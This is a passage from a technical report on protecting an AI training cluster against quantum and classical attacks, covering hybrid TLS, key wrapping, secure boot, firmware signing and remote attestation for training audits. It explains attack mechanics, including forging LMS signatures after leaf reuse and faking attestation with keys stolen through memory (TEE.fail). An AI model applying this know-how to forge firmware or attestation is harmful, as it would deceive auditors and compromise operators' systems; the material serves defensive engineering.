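The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the TLS standards, has argued for more than a year about whether to standardise ML-KEM on its own as well as in hybrids. The NSA prefers single algorithms. It has confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, considers hybrids an unnecessary source of complexity and errors, and points out that operators would later need a second migration to remove the older algorithm. Germany's and France's cyber agencies recommend hybrids.

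The most persistent critic of the NSA's position is Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed X25519. He has written about it in a series of blog posts running from October 2025 to cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026). He objects to the way the IETF has handled dissent and suspects the NSA of using its purchasing power to weaken a standard. His technical argument, which doesn't depend on that suspicion, is that X25519 adds almost no overhead to ML-KEM and keeps today's attackers out if the newer algorithm or its software turns out to be faulty. For example, Google and Cloudflare had tested the post-quantum algorithm SIKE together with X25519 before researchers broke SIKE on a laptop in 2022, so the break didn't expose their test traffic.

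When Meta introduced hybrid key exchange internally, its engineers found a bug in the cryptographic library that appeared only when several threads used it at once, according to The Blaze's *Cryptography keeps your data safe and the internet running*. In a hybrid, the established algorithm can limit the damage from faults in new code, but combining two algorithms also creates more places for faults.

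In practice, the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA's December 2026 advisory restates its requirement for ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 but also points operators to the hybrid key exchange methods in the standard RFC 10024. Operators can meet both preferences by combining ML-KEM-1024 with the elliptic curve P-384.

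In November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group encouraged hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations, and asked for designs that let operators replace a single scheme quickly. It also urged NIST to standardise more varied public-key systems, even if they are less efficient. Days later, Cloudflare's chief executive advised organisations to assume that systems using RSA and elliptic curves could be vulnerable, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026). If he is right, the classical half of today's hybrids adds less security than their designers expected, though the hybrids would still be as strong as ML-KEM.

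For key exchange, Bernstein's argument is stronger, because the second algorithm adds 32 bytes in each direction and most TLS software already includes it. For signatures on a training record, the NSA is right that adding an elliptic-curve algorithm helps little, but SLH-DSA is a better choice for the second algorithm.

### Copying a checkpoint over hybrid TLS

Suppose a host in the first data centre copies part of a checkpoint to a server in the second. With TLS 1.3 and the most common hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, the connection starts as follows:

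1. The host creates a fresh key pair for each algorithm and sends both public keys, 1,216 bytes in all.
2. The server creates its own X25519 key pair and locks a random secret with the host's ML-KEM key. It returns its X25519 public key and the ciphertext, which together take up 1,120 bytes.
3. Both machines combine the X25519 and ML-KEM secrets, together with a hash of the messages so far, to derive symmetric keys.
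4. The server sends its certificate and signs a hash of the conversation. Between data centres, the host should do the same, so that each side knows whom it is talking to.
5. Each side sends a keyed hash of the whole conversation, which would reveal any tampering. The checkpoint then travels under AES.

An eavesdropper who records this connection would later have to break both X25519 and ML-KEM to read the checkpoint. The certificates in step 4 can still use elliptic curves without exposing recorded traffic. Once a quantum computer can break elliptic curves, though, an attacker could use it to impersonate the second data centre and receive checkpoints directly from the host.

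Meta measured about 40% more processor cycles early in its hybrid rollout. The larger first message sometimes did not fit in one network packet, which could add a round trip, so Meta used ML-KEM-512 for some internal connections. This overhead matters for a service that opens millions of short connections, but the developer of the example run opens only a few long ones. Even if each of the 2,000 hosts used its own connection to copy its share of a checkpoint, the key exchanges would add less than 5 megabytes to the 5.7 terabytes copied. The developer therefore has no reason to use the smaller ML-KEM version and can choose ML-KEM-1024 with P-384.

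### How much traffic is already protected

Browsers have adopted post-quantum encryption quickly. BetaNews' *Cloudflare report shows how AI bots, encryption, and growing attacks* (2025) reports that the share of Cloudflare's traffic using it rose from 29% at the start of 2025 to 52% that December. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that by December 2026 it protected 73% of connections people opened in a browser, but only 18% of origin servers (the machines hosting the websites behind Cloudflare) supported it. Browsers update automatically, but somebody has to upgrade each server. A training cluster is like the origin servers in this respect, so its operator shouldn't be reassured by the browser figure.

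The hybrid methods in RFC 10024 work only with TLS 1.3, so a storage system that still uses TLS 1.2 has to be upgraded first. The NSA considers that upgrade one of the quickest ways to reduce exposure, because it often takes only a settings change. Ryan notes that OpenSSH, which many administrators use for remote login, also supports ML-KEM.

Ivezic (2026) reports in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* that MITRE, a US research organisation, found suppliers delivering post-quantum key exchange while signatures lagged. On 3 December 2026, Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline for completing both key exchange and signatures from 2029 to 2027. Post-quantum signatures are difficult to adopt on the web partly because a connection with post-quantum certificates exchanges about 15 kilobytes of data. Cloudflare plans to solve this with Merkle Tree Certificates, which replace several signatures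 with a short hash-tree proof. The developer of the example run doesn't have to wait for them, because it can issue its own ML-DSA certificates to its hosts, and 15 kilobytes is trivial on a connection that carries terabytes.

### The keys that protect stored weights

A thief can also harvest data by copying an encrypted disk. Storage systems usually encrypt each checkpoint with its own AES-256 key and then encrypt, or "wrap", that key under a master key. They often store the wrapped key beside the checkpoint. If the master key is another AES-256 key, a quantum computer doesn't help the thief. If the system wraps the keys with RSA or an elliptic-curve method, the thief can keep the files until a quantum computer can unwrap the keys.

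The developer can fix this without re-encrypting 13.6 petabytes. It needs to unwrap the 2,400 checkpoint keys, which take up only 77 kilobytes, and rewrap them under an AES-256 master key. It must then delete every copy of the old wrapped keys, including those in backups. Rewrapping can't protect a checkpoint that someone has already copied together with its old wrapped key.

When a shared AES master key isn't practical, for example when one company stores encrypted weights for another, the sender can use ML-KEM-1024 to establish a fresh secret and encrypt the checkpoint key with it. This adds about 4 MB across all 2,400 checkpoints. As with signatures, a more cautious choice is practical for stored files. Once HQC is a finished standard, adding its largest version would take about 35 MB more and protect the keys even if someone broke ML-KEM. FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, is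 already available for the same purpose, though NIST has not standardised it.

### The links between GPUs

Most traffic inside the cluster never uses TLS. GPUs in one server exchange data over direct links such as Nvidia's NVLink, and GPUs in different servers use InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet that bypasses the main processors. Nvidia's Hopper generation can encrypt data between the CPU and the GPU but not on NVLink. The later Blackwell generation adds NVLink encryption. Between servers, the usual protocols don't encrypt traffic by default. Some network cards can encrypt it in hardware, but operators have to buy them, turn encryption on and distribute the keys.

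The encrypted links use AES, which quantum computers don't threaten. The weak point is how the two ends agree on the AES key, often with elliptic curves, so the operator should ask suppliers when they will add ML-KEM.

Harvesting everything on these links would be impractical. At 400 gigabits a second per GPU, a common speed, 16,000 GPUs can send enough data to fill 13.6 petabytes of storage in 17 seconds. But an intruder could collect only the weights, which large training programs often split among GPUs and send across the network in pieces at every step. At two bytes per parameter, a complete copy of a model as large as Meta's takes up only 810 gigabytes. If the network is unencrypted, an intruder who can tap enough links could collect that copy in the last hour of the run and read it immediately, without a quantum computer.

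## Securing boot firmware and hardware keys

A strong signature scheme gives no protection if an attacker controls the program that checks the signatures. Secure boot is meant to prevent this, and its first check depends on code and keys that nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory.

### From power-on to the GPU driver

Details differ between makers, but a host in the example run goes through roughly these steps:

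1. A small security processor runs code from read-only memory (ROM), which is part of the silicon. The ROM code hashes the public key that came with the boot firmware and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer burns once.
2. If the two match, the ROM code uses the key to verify the signature on the boot firmware. It also compares the firmware's version number with a minimum recorded in fuses, so that an attacker can't reinstall an old, genuinely signed version with a known flaw.
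3. The boot firmware verifies the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system. Most servers use UEFI Secure Boot for this, which keeps one list of approved signers and programs and another of revoked ones.
4. The boot loader verifies the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel verifies the GPU driver.
5. The driver asks each GPU to load its firmware. The GPU has its own ROM and security processor, which check that firmware first.

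NVIDIA describes the first two steps this way for BlueField, its network processor. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the security processor starts independently of the host, according to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* in the Linux kernel documentation. The driver then sends the security processor the location of the next firmware program, along with a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature.

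A forger who has computed the private key behind step 2 can sign boot firmware that skips step 3, or that performs it correctly and then alters the kernel in memory. Sound ML-DSA signatures on the boot loader, kernel and driver don't prevent this, because the forged firmware controls whether they are checked. Storing only a hash of the public key in the fuses doesn't help either, because every firmware release includes the full public key, and a quantum computer could compute the private key from that alone.

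The GPU's boot chain is separate from the host's, so an attacker who installs forged host firmware still can't sign forged GPU firmware, but can change the training program and data that reach the GPU. An attacker who breaks the GPU maker's RSA key can run code beneath the driver, possibly on all 16,000 GPUs.

### Why this layer comes first

If the ROM code can check only RSA signatures, no update will let it check ML-DSA ones. The operator can add post-quantum checks to later programs, but a forger who defeats step 2 can replace those programs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NSA's advisory of 2 December 2026 singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust as particularly hard to update. According to MeriTalk, the agency warned that operators who buy equipment without quantum-resistant protection may have to replace it.

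A server bought this month may run until the end of 2031. Quantum Computing Report puts Intel's hardware lead time at five years, so a chip whose design starts now would reach customers around 2031 and could still be in use in 2036. Its designer has to choose the ROM's algorithm long before anyone knows when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA.

Step 3 is easier to repair because the code that performs it is firmware. The UEFI Forum, the industry body that maintains the UEFI specification, acknowledges that Secure Boot widely uses RSA-2048 and that RSA-2048 is vulnerable to quantum attack. Its post-quantum plan was still a draft in April 2026, according to its slides (UEFI Forum, 2026). Server makers could in principle add post-quantum algorithms to existing machines with a firmware update, as long as step 2 can still distinguish genuine updates from forged ones.

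### Choosing how to sign firmware

For firmware, the NSA recommends LMS with 192-bit hashes and also accepts XMSS, while it lists ML-DSA-87 for signatures in general (Stern, 2026, conference presentation). LMS and XMSS suit ROM well because the chip only has to compute hashes to check a signature. This keeps the checking code short, which matters because nobody can correct ROM later. The difficulty is that the signer must record every used leaf without a single mistake.

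SLH-DSA doesn't need that record, but its signatures take longer to verify. A short delay at startup is acceptable for a server that runs for weeks between restarts. ML-DSA is fast and needs no record either, but if a lattice attack became practical, the owner of a chip whose ROM accepts only ML-DSA would have to discard the chip. This risk is a reason to prefer hash-based signatures in ROM and to keep ML-DSA for firmware that the operator can update.

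Chip designers can also require two signatures. OpenTitan's open-source security chip requires both a P-256 elliptic-curve signature and an SLH-DSA signature, according to *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open design that chip makers can build into their own processors. It pairs a P-384 elliptic-curve signature with either an LMS or an ML-DSA-87 signature. In both designs, the elliptic-curve signature guards against a bug in the new post-quantum code or a mistake by the signing service, but only until a quantum computer can forge it.

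Signing firmware with both LMS and ML-DSA would provide two quantum-resistant signatures, but Caliptra doesn't support this combination because a fuse setting commits each chip to one or the other.

### Why an LMS key must never reuse a leaf

Caliptra's version of LMS uses a Merkle tree with 15 levels and therefore 32,768 leaves. Each leaf is a one-time key with 51 hash chains of 15 steps. The signer writes the firmware's hash as 48 hexadecimal digits, one per chain, and uses the other three chains for the checksum. For a digit of 9, the signature contains the value nine steps along that digit's chain.

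If the signer uses the same leaf for two firmware releases, the forger can start from the lower of the two revealed values on each chain. For example, if a chain's digit is 9 for one release and 4 for the other, the forger can produce any digit from 4 upwards. Ignoring the checksum, the forger could produce every digit of roughly one random hash in two billion for a typical pair of releases, and a single GPU can test that many hashes in about a second. On a rough estimate, the checksum multiplies the work by tens of thousands, to hours or days on one GPU. The forger can then sign their own firmware without a quantum computer or a flaw in SHA-256.

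Leaves are usually reused by accident rather than through an attack. If a company restores its signing server from last week's backup, the record of used leaves also goes back a week, and the server may sign with those leaves again. Two servers that share a copy of the key for failover can both use the same leaf. A server can also crash after releasing a signature but before recording it, then reuse the leaf when it restarts. Copying and restoring keys is good practice with RSA, so staff who have managed RSA keys for years may make these mistakes.

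NIST's rules therefore require a hardware module that never exports the private key. A sound module records a leaf as used before it releases the signature, so a crash may waste a leaf but won't cause one to be reused. Losing a leaf hardly matters, since 32,768 leaves would last almost 90 years at one signature a day. In case a module breaks, the maker can create separate keys in separate modules and approve all of them in advance. Caliptra supports this with a hash, stored in fuses, that covers up to 32 LMS keys. If the maker is no longer sure which of a key's leaves have been used, it can revoke that key with another fuse and sign with the next key.

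An operator can detect some leaf reuse without access to the supplier's systems, because every LMS signature contains its leaf number. If two different firmware files are signed with the same key and leaf number, the supplier has reused a leaf. The operator can only compare files it has seen, so it can't detect reuse in a test build that the supplier signed but never released.

### What current products support

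Caliptra's version numbers refer to designs, and chips that use the latest design may reach customers years later. A CHIPS Alliance (2025) roadmap dates version 1.0 to February 2024 and version 2.0, which added ML-DSA-87, to April 2025. According to the CHIPS Alliance specification, checking the LMS signature was optional in version 1.1, so a server with Caliptra may verify only an elliptic-curve signature. Version 2.1 followed in October 2025, according to ABI Research. It includes a Microsoft design for ML-DSA and ML-KEM hardware with protection against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a chip's running time or power use.

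Caliptra can require firmware signatures from both the chip maker and the machine's owner. If the developer of the example run held the owner key, someone who had forged the chip maker's signature would still need the developer's. This meaningfully improves security if different companies hold the two keys and both keys use a post-quantum algorithm.

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that OpenTitan chips made by Nuvoton were shipping in Chromebooks, with secure boot based on SLH-DSA. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* confirms that the signature-checking code is in ROM. Google expected to start using the chip in its own data centres later in 2026, and has begun work on a second generation that will support ML-DSA. According to lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, the project approved the necessary coprocessor changes in December 2025.

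Among server processor makers, Intel has the clearest record of delivering post-quantum protections. Its annual security report (Intel, 2026) says that quantum-resistant checks on server microcode began with the Xeon 6 with P-cores in 2024. Microcode is the built-in program that defines how a processor carries out its instructions. The report describes firmware signing as "nearing completion" and promises post-quantum algorithms in all new platforms by 2030. It is also a marketing document that compares Intel favourably with AMD on many pages. A buyer shouldn't take the microcode check as evidence that the whole boot chain is ready.

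AMD's newest server processor, code-named Venice, has a root of trust with 4,096-bit RSA and post-quantum algorithms, according to StorageReview. In its own announcement, AMD (2026) promises only a "hardened security foundation" and names no algorithm. Venice was in production by the summer, and its roll-out was planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 (ABI Research, 2026), but TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* reports that the full range won't ship until 2027. AMD also advertises secure boot for its MI400 GPUs but doesn't name the signature algorithm in the announcement.

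The Linux kernel documentation for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs describes an RSA-3072 firmware signature but no post-quantum one. It comes with a warning that details may change, so the buyer should ask NVIDIA. A host that combines a Xeon 6 with Blackwell GPUs could thus check its microcode with a quantum-resistant signature but its boot loader with RSA-2048 and its GPU firmware with RSA-3072, and an attacker who can break RSA could forge either of the last two.

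### The AMD microcode flaw

A new signature algorithm doesn't help if the code around it is wrong. In 2025, Google researchers disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD processors verify microcode updates. A signature covers the hash of a file, so two files with the same hash share a valid signature. AMD had used CMAC as its hash function (Openwall, 2025). CMAC is a message authentication code, designed for two parties who share a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can construct different files that produce the same value.

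TechSpot reports that AMD had used a public example key from NIST's documentation since the first Zen processors. RSA and AES both worked as designed, so replacing RSA with ML-DSA would not have helped.

The flaw affects processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026). An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine first, which limits the danger from outsiders. But confidential computing is supposed to limit what administrators can do. According to the official entry at GCVE (2025), false microcode could expose or alter a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. This is AMD's technology for shielding a customer's program from the operator of the server, who may be the party under suspicion in a training audit.

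Ubuntu's engineers point out that an operating-system update can't fully repair the flaw, so the operator has to install new boot firmware from the server's manufacturer. AhnLab's *AMD Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-56161)* lists the versions that contain the fix, such as MilanPI 1.0.0.F for the EPYC 7003 series. Depending on other manufacturers also disrupted the disclosure. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports that an Asus web page mentioned the patch in January 2025, before AMD and Google had announced the problem.

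### PKfail and the leaked test keys

PKfail, which the security firm Binarly disclosed in July 2024, was caused by test keys left in shipped products, not by a mathematical error. UEFI Secure Boot has a master key, the Platform Key, whose holder can change the lists of approved and revoked signers. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to many computer makers, included a test key in its sample code and expected each maker to replace it. Binarly found hundreds of products that still used a test key, even though the keys' certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST".

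In December 2022, someone working for several device makers put the private half of one test key in a public GitHub repository. *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a report that the leak compromised more than 200 models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro. Candid.Technology reports that over 10% of the files in Binarly's collection of firmware from the previous decade used an untrusted Platform Key, the earliest from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024. That share covers all the test keys, but only one private key is known to have leaked.

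Owners could repair PKfail by installing the manufacturer's latest firmware, because the Platform Key is in memory that an update can rewrite. Leaked keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the firmware beneath UEFI, are much harder to fix. Binarly (2025) still found affected devices two years after the largest leaks, because the hash of the key is in the hardware's fuses, which an update cannot rewrite. A machine whose fuses accept only a broken algorithm would have the same problem. After finding PKfail, Binarly's researchers also found a test key in Supermicro's management controllers (*PKfail*, LABScon 2024 slides).

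### What to ask and test before accepting hardware

The buyer should ask for a diagram of the boot chain that names the signature algorithm and hash function at every step, for the host, the management controller, the network cards and the GPUs. A label such as "post-quantum ready" is not specific enough. For each step, the supplier should state whether the check is active in the delivered machine, whether an update can change it, who holds the signing key and how many spare keys remain. If the supplier signs with LMS, the buyer should also ask how it backs up its signing service, because a backup that copies the private key is a warning sign.

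The contract can refer to existing standards. Gupta (2025) lists NIST's guidelines on firmware resilience (SP 800-193) and the Open Compute Project's documents on secure boot and recovery. The NIST guidelines require a machine to protect its firmware, detect changes to it and recover from them. Independent reviews are available for some designs. In 2023, Microsoft hired NCC Group (2023) to examine Caliptra under an Open Compute Project programme. A buyer can ask for an equivalent report on the chip it is buying.

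The tests below need only a few sample machines, except for the last three, which a script can run on all 2,000 hosts.

| Test | Result to require |
|---|---|
| Change one byte of the signed firmware | The machine won't start it |
| If there are two signatures, damage each in turn | The machine rejects the firmware both times |
| Install an older version that the maker has withdrawn for security reasons | The machine rejects it |
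| Corrupt the stored firmware | The machine detects the damage and restores a good copy |
| Read the Secure Boot settings and the name of the Platform Key | Secure Boot is on, and the key isn't a test key |
| Read the settings of the security chip | Production mode, debugging locked, protection against old versions on |
| Compare firmware versions with the makers' security notices | No version older than the repaired one |

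The first two tests require writing the altered firmware directly into the machine's memory chip, because the ordinary update program may run its own check and reject the file before it reaches the ROM code. The second test matters most for a post-quantum purchase, because a machine that starts with a damaged LMS or ML-DSA signature is relying on the elliptic-curve signature alone.

Outdated firmware is a practical danger. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes an attack that lets EPYC 7003 processors run unsigned boot loaders if their firmware predates a 2021 fix. Servers bought second-hand or kept in storage may still have such firmware. In December 2025, the NSA published instructions for verifying Secure Boot settings and correcting mistakes, according to *NSA Releases Guidance to Mitigate UEFI Secure Boot Vulnerabilities* (Collins, 2025).

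The operator should repeat the last three tests after every repair, because a technician may turn Secure Boot off to finish the job and forget to turn it back on. In a post on NVIDIA's forum, *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, a user with a faulty machine reports that Secure Boot blocked the driver for NVIDIA's own diagnostic program. The example run's roughly 860 interruptions would give technicians many chances to make this mistake.

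## Checking remotely what machines are running

Acceptance tests don't show an auditor what a machine is running a month later. Remote attestation lets the auditor check this from a distance. A chip in the machine signs a statement of the machine's hardware and software, and the auditor verifies the signature and compares the statement with what the developer promised. This works only if nobody else can sign with the chip's key and nobody can change the software unnoticed after the chip has measured it.

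### Confidential computing

Encryption usually protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data before working on it. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read or alter a program's memory while it runs. Confidential computing prevents this by running the program in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system.

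Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a server under the control of a program called the hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's memory controller encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory. A small security processor on the same chip provides the key, and the hypervisor never has access to it. Other hardware checks stop the hypervisor from swapping in old memory contents, but it can still shut the virtual machine down.

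According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's GPUs have offered similar protection since the Hopper generation, but only when used with a processor that has TDX or SEV. The GPU blocks the host from accessing part of its memory, and the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

NVIDIA has published little about how this works inside the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100 by reading every address in its main control area from outside. With the protection on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and most of their functions are undocumented. The paper also found that the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU's control processor but not the markers showing their place in the queue. A malicious host might therefore be able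 to reorder, repeat or drop commands without decrypting them. For a training audit, such tampering would be more serious than the leak of information about the commands.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the auditor wants to check one of the 2,000 hosts in the example run. The host has an AMD processor and eight NVIDIA GPUs, and the training program runs in a protected virtual machine.

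1. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. The virtual machine passes it to the AMD security processor when it requests a statement. An old statement, made before someone tampered with the machine, wouldn't contain this number.
2. The security processor looks up the measurement that it made when the virtual machine started. This is a SHA-384 hash covering the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel, its startup files and settings, and the initial state of the processor.
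3. The security processor puts the nonce, the measurement and its own firmware versions into a report of about 1.2 kilobytes and signs it with ECDSA P-384. It derives the signing key from secrets fused into that particular chip and from the firmware versions.
4. The auditor downloads AMD's certificate for the chip's key. An intermediate AMD key signed this certificate, and AMD's root key signed the intermediate one. Both are 4,096-bit RSA keys. The auditor compares the root key with a copy obtained earlier, since an attacker on the network could supply a false one, and checks that AMD hasn't revoked the chip's certificate.
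5. The auditor compares the measurement with a reference value calculated from the approved software. The nonce must match, debugging must be off, and the firmware must be recent enough.
6. A program in the virtual machine, which the auditor has now checked, requests a signed report from each GPU. Five certificates connect the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root key. The program compares up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings with reference values that NVIDIA publishes in signed files.

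The security processor computes the measurement in step 2 one memory page at a time:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ SHA-384(page) ‖ address ‖ type ‖ permissions)

Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, therefore changes the final value. This sensitivity also makes the reference value hard to calculate. Asad and colleagues note that the auditor must be able to rebuild every component exactly, and that a single timestamp inside a program file is enough to cause a mismatch.

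The signature algorithms differ between makers, but a quantum computer would break all of them:

| Signature on | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | ECDSA P-384 | ECDSA P-256 | ECDSA, probably P-384 |
| The chip's certificate | RSA-4096 | ECDSA P-256 | ECDSA, probably P-384 |
| The root certificate | RSA-4096 | ECDSA P-256 | ECDSA, probably P-384 |

Intel's documentation specifies P-256 for TDX statements. The evidence for NVIDIA is indirect. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't name the algorithms in their white paper, but an IETF page on NVIDIA's reference values shows a certificate with an ECDSA signature of the right length for P-384. That certificate appears to belong to a network card, so a buyer should ask NVIDIA which algorithm its GPUs use.

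According to Intel (2026), its attestation service can check the CPU and up to eight GPUs of a host with Intel processors in one request. Checking the whole cluster would therefore take 2,000 requests. The service normally forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA and issues no result if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attesting a TDX virtual machine with an H200 GPU took an average of 1.16 seconds. At that speed, checking all the hosts one after another would take about 39 minutes, and checking them in parallel would take far less time.

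A correct statement shows which software the machine loaded, not whether that software is safe. If the approved kernel contains a flaw, an intruder can exploit it after the measurement, and later statements will contain the same value as before the intrusion.

### Binding a checkpoint to its code and data

An auditor of a training run also needs to know that the approved software produced a particular model from particular data. In July 2024, the start-up Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published AICert, a proof of concept for checking this. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers.

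A TPM contains registers that software can add to but not freely overwrite. To record a file, the machine hashes the register's old value together with the file's hash and stores the result. As the machine starts, it records its firmware, boot loader and important system files this way. AICert then records the training settings and data, runs the training and records the resulting weights. The TPM's signature on the registers connects the weights to everything recorded before them.

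Nobody outside the project had audited AICert, which covered only fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data. It relied on virtual TPMs, so a verifier also had to trust the software that simulated them, and it didn't yet use confidential GPUs. Aguirre and Millet suggest that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. But a hash can identify a dataset without showing that it is harmless, and they list detecting poisoned data as unsolved.

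Later projects have addressed other parts of the problem. *Atlas* (2025) tracks a model's origins throughout its life but leaves the coordination of several protected machines during training to future work, and the example run would need to coordinate 2,000. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) presents a design for older GPUs that lack confidential computing. A protected program on the CPU holds the model, sends the heavy calculations to the GPU and repeats a random sample of them to catch false results. Keeping a 405-billion-parameter model on the CPU side would probably slow training severely. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a system that needs only small changes to the training code and streams its evidence to the verifier, because the evidence is too large to store on the training machine.

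The example run could combine these ideas with the 64-byte field that carries the nonce. Each hour, every host would write a short manifest with the hashes of the program, the settings, the data, the previous checkpoint and that host's share of the new one. The host would add the auditor's nonce, hash the manifest and put the result in the field. With 2,000 hosts and 2,400 checkpoints, the run would produce 4.8 million statements, totaling almost 6 gigabytes.

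The security processor signs whatever the virtual machine puts in that field, so the manifest is reliable only if the measured software filled it in correctly. The measurement at startup doesn't cover files that the virtual machine loads later, so the developer has to include the training program in the startup files or put it on a disk whose Merkle root the measured kernel checks. The hosts must also attest to one another before exchanging gradients, or an unchecked machine could send altered gradients into the run.

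### What a forger could claim

Someone who could compute a chip's private key from its certificate could use a laptop to sign any measurement and any nonce. If they broke one of the keys that certify NVIDIA's GPUs, they could make a machine anywhere appear to be a genuine, correctly configured GPU. The auditor's checks would pass, because every signature and measurement would match.

The forger could also steal the model. Many confidential systems release the key to encrypted data only to a machine that passes attestation. If the example run protected its checkpoints this way, a forged statement would be enough to obtain the AES key, even though AES itself remained secure.

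Old statements would also lose their value, like other old signatures, unless an independent party could show that they existed before the break. The nonce wouldn't prove a statement's age, because a forger could put a nonce from 2026 in a new statement and sign it.

### Attestation keys stolen through memory

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can read these keys without breaking the signature algorithm. Their attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. SGX, in the table below, is Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs.

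| Attack | Result | Approximate cost | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Read or altered protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP machines with DDR4 memory | $50 | Outside the protection they promise |
| WireTap | Extracted an attestation key from an Intel SGX machine with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Outside the protection Intel promises |
| TEE.fail | Extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Outside the protection they promise; no fix planned |

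The Hacker News (2025) quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying some of the keys came from fully updated machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. The TEE.fail researchers used a stolen key to sign a TDX statement with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Intel can't repair the memory encryption with a microcode update. AMD responded to an earlier attack, BadRAM, by adding a memory check at startup and reporting the result in its attestation statements.

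The TEE.fail researchers also ran AI programs on unprotected hardware while passing NVIDIA's attestation, without needing a GPU's key. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* says that NVIDIA's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker could present a GPU's genuine report as evidence for work done elsewhere. The checks on a GPU also depend on the CPU side being trustworthy, and a stolen CPU key removes that assurance.

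Attackers don't always need physical access. In May 2026, Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only way to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone with this secret can compute the key for every firmware version, including versions released after the theft. AMD has patched the initial flaw, but an update can't replace the secret, which is fused into the chip.

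The makers' position makes sense for a cloud customer, who often has good reason to believe that Amazon or Microsoft won't attach equipment to its own servers. In a training audit, however, the cluster's owner may be the suspect and has unlimited access to the machines. Asad and colleagues state that AMD's design trusts whoever physically hosts the hardware. An auditor who doesn't trust the owner can't treat attestation from these machines as proof.

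A stolen attestation key has the same effect as a broken one, and the thief needs no quantum computer. Replacing ECDSA with ML-DSA wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker could read an ML-DSA key from memory just as easily. But theft is a smaller-scale threat than breaking a maker's root key, which would let a forger impersonate any number of chips. A thief gets one machine's key at a time, and the maker can revoke it if someone reports the theft.

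AMD's usual statements contain a number that identifies the chip, so the auditor can partly defend against an owner who claims machines that don't exist by requiring 2,000 different numbers from 2,000 hosts. Stealing that many keys at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours, which would delay a determined owner by only three weeks. AMD also offers cloud providers an alternative signing key whose statements leave out the chip's number. The auditor should refuse statements signed with that key, because an owner could use one stolen key of this type to fake many machines.

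### Progress on post-quantum attestation

The standards are ahead of the products in supporting post-quantum cryptography. Server components use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) to identify themselves, report measurements and set up encrypted connections, and NVIDIA's driver uses it to agree on keys with the GPU. The industry body DMTF published version 1.4 on 15 May 2025 (*Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, 2025). It was the first version with post-quantum algorithms for both authentication and key exchange, according to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*, and it supports ML-DSA, SLH-DSA and ML-KEM at all security levels. A new TPM specification, version 185, adds ML-DSA and ML-KEM, according to Milburn's *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* (2026).

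Neither specification changes chips that are already in servers. StorageNewsletter quotes Intel's chief Xeon architect, who calls post-quantum resilience a goal for the company's platforms "in the coming years". In the same article, the technology chief of the server maker HPE claims that its servers already use post-quantum cryptography. Neither of them promises post-quantum signatures on TDX statements. A buyer should ask for those signatures and for post-quantum certificates all the way to the maker's root, because an attacker who breaks RSA can still impersonate the holder of an ML-DSA key that only an RSA key certifies.

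The makers will also have to change their formats, because an ML-DSA-87 signature is about 72 times as long as a P-256 signature and about four times as long as AMD's whole report.

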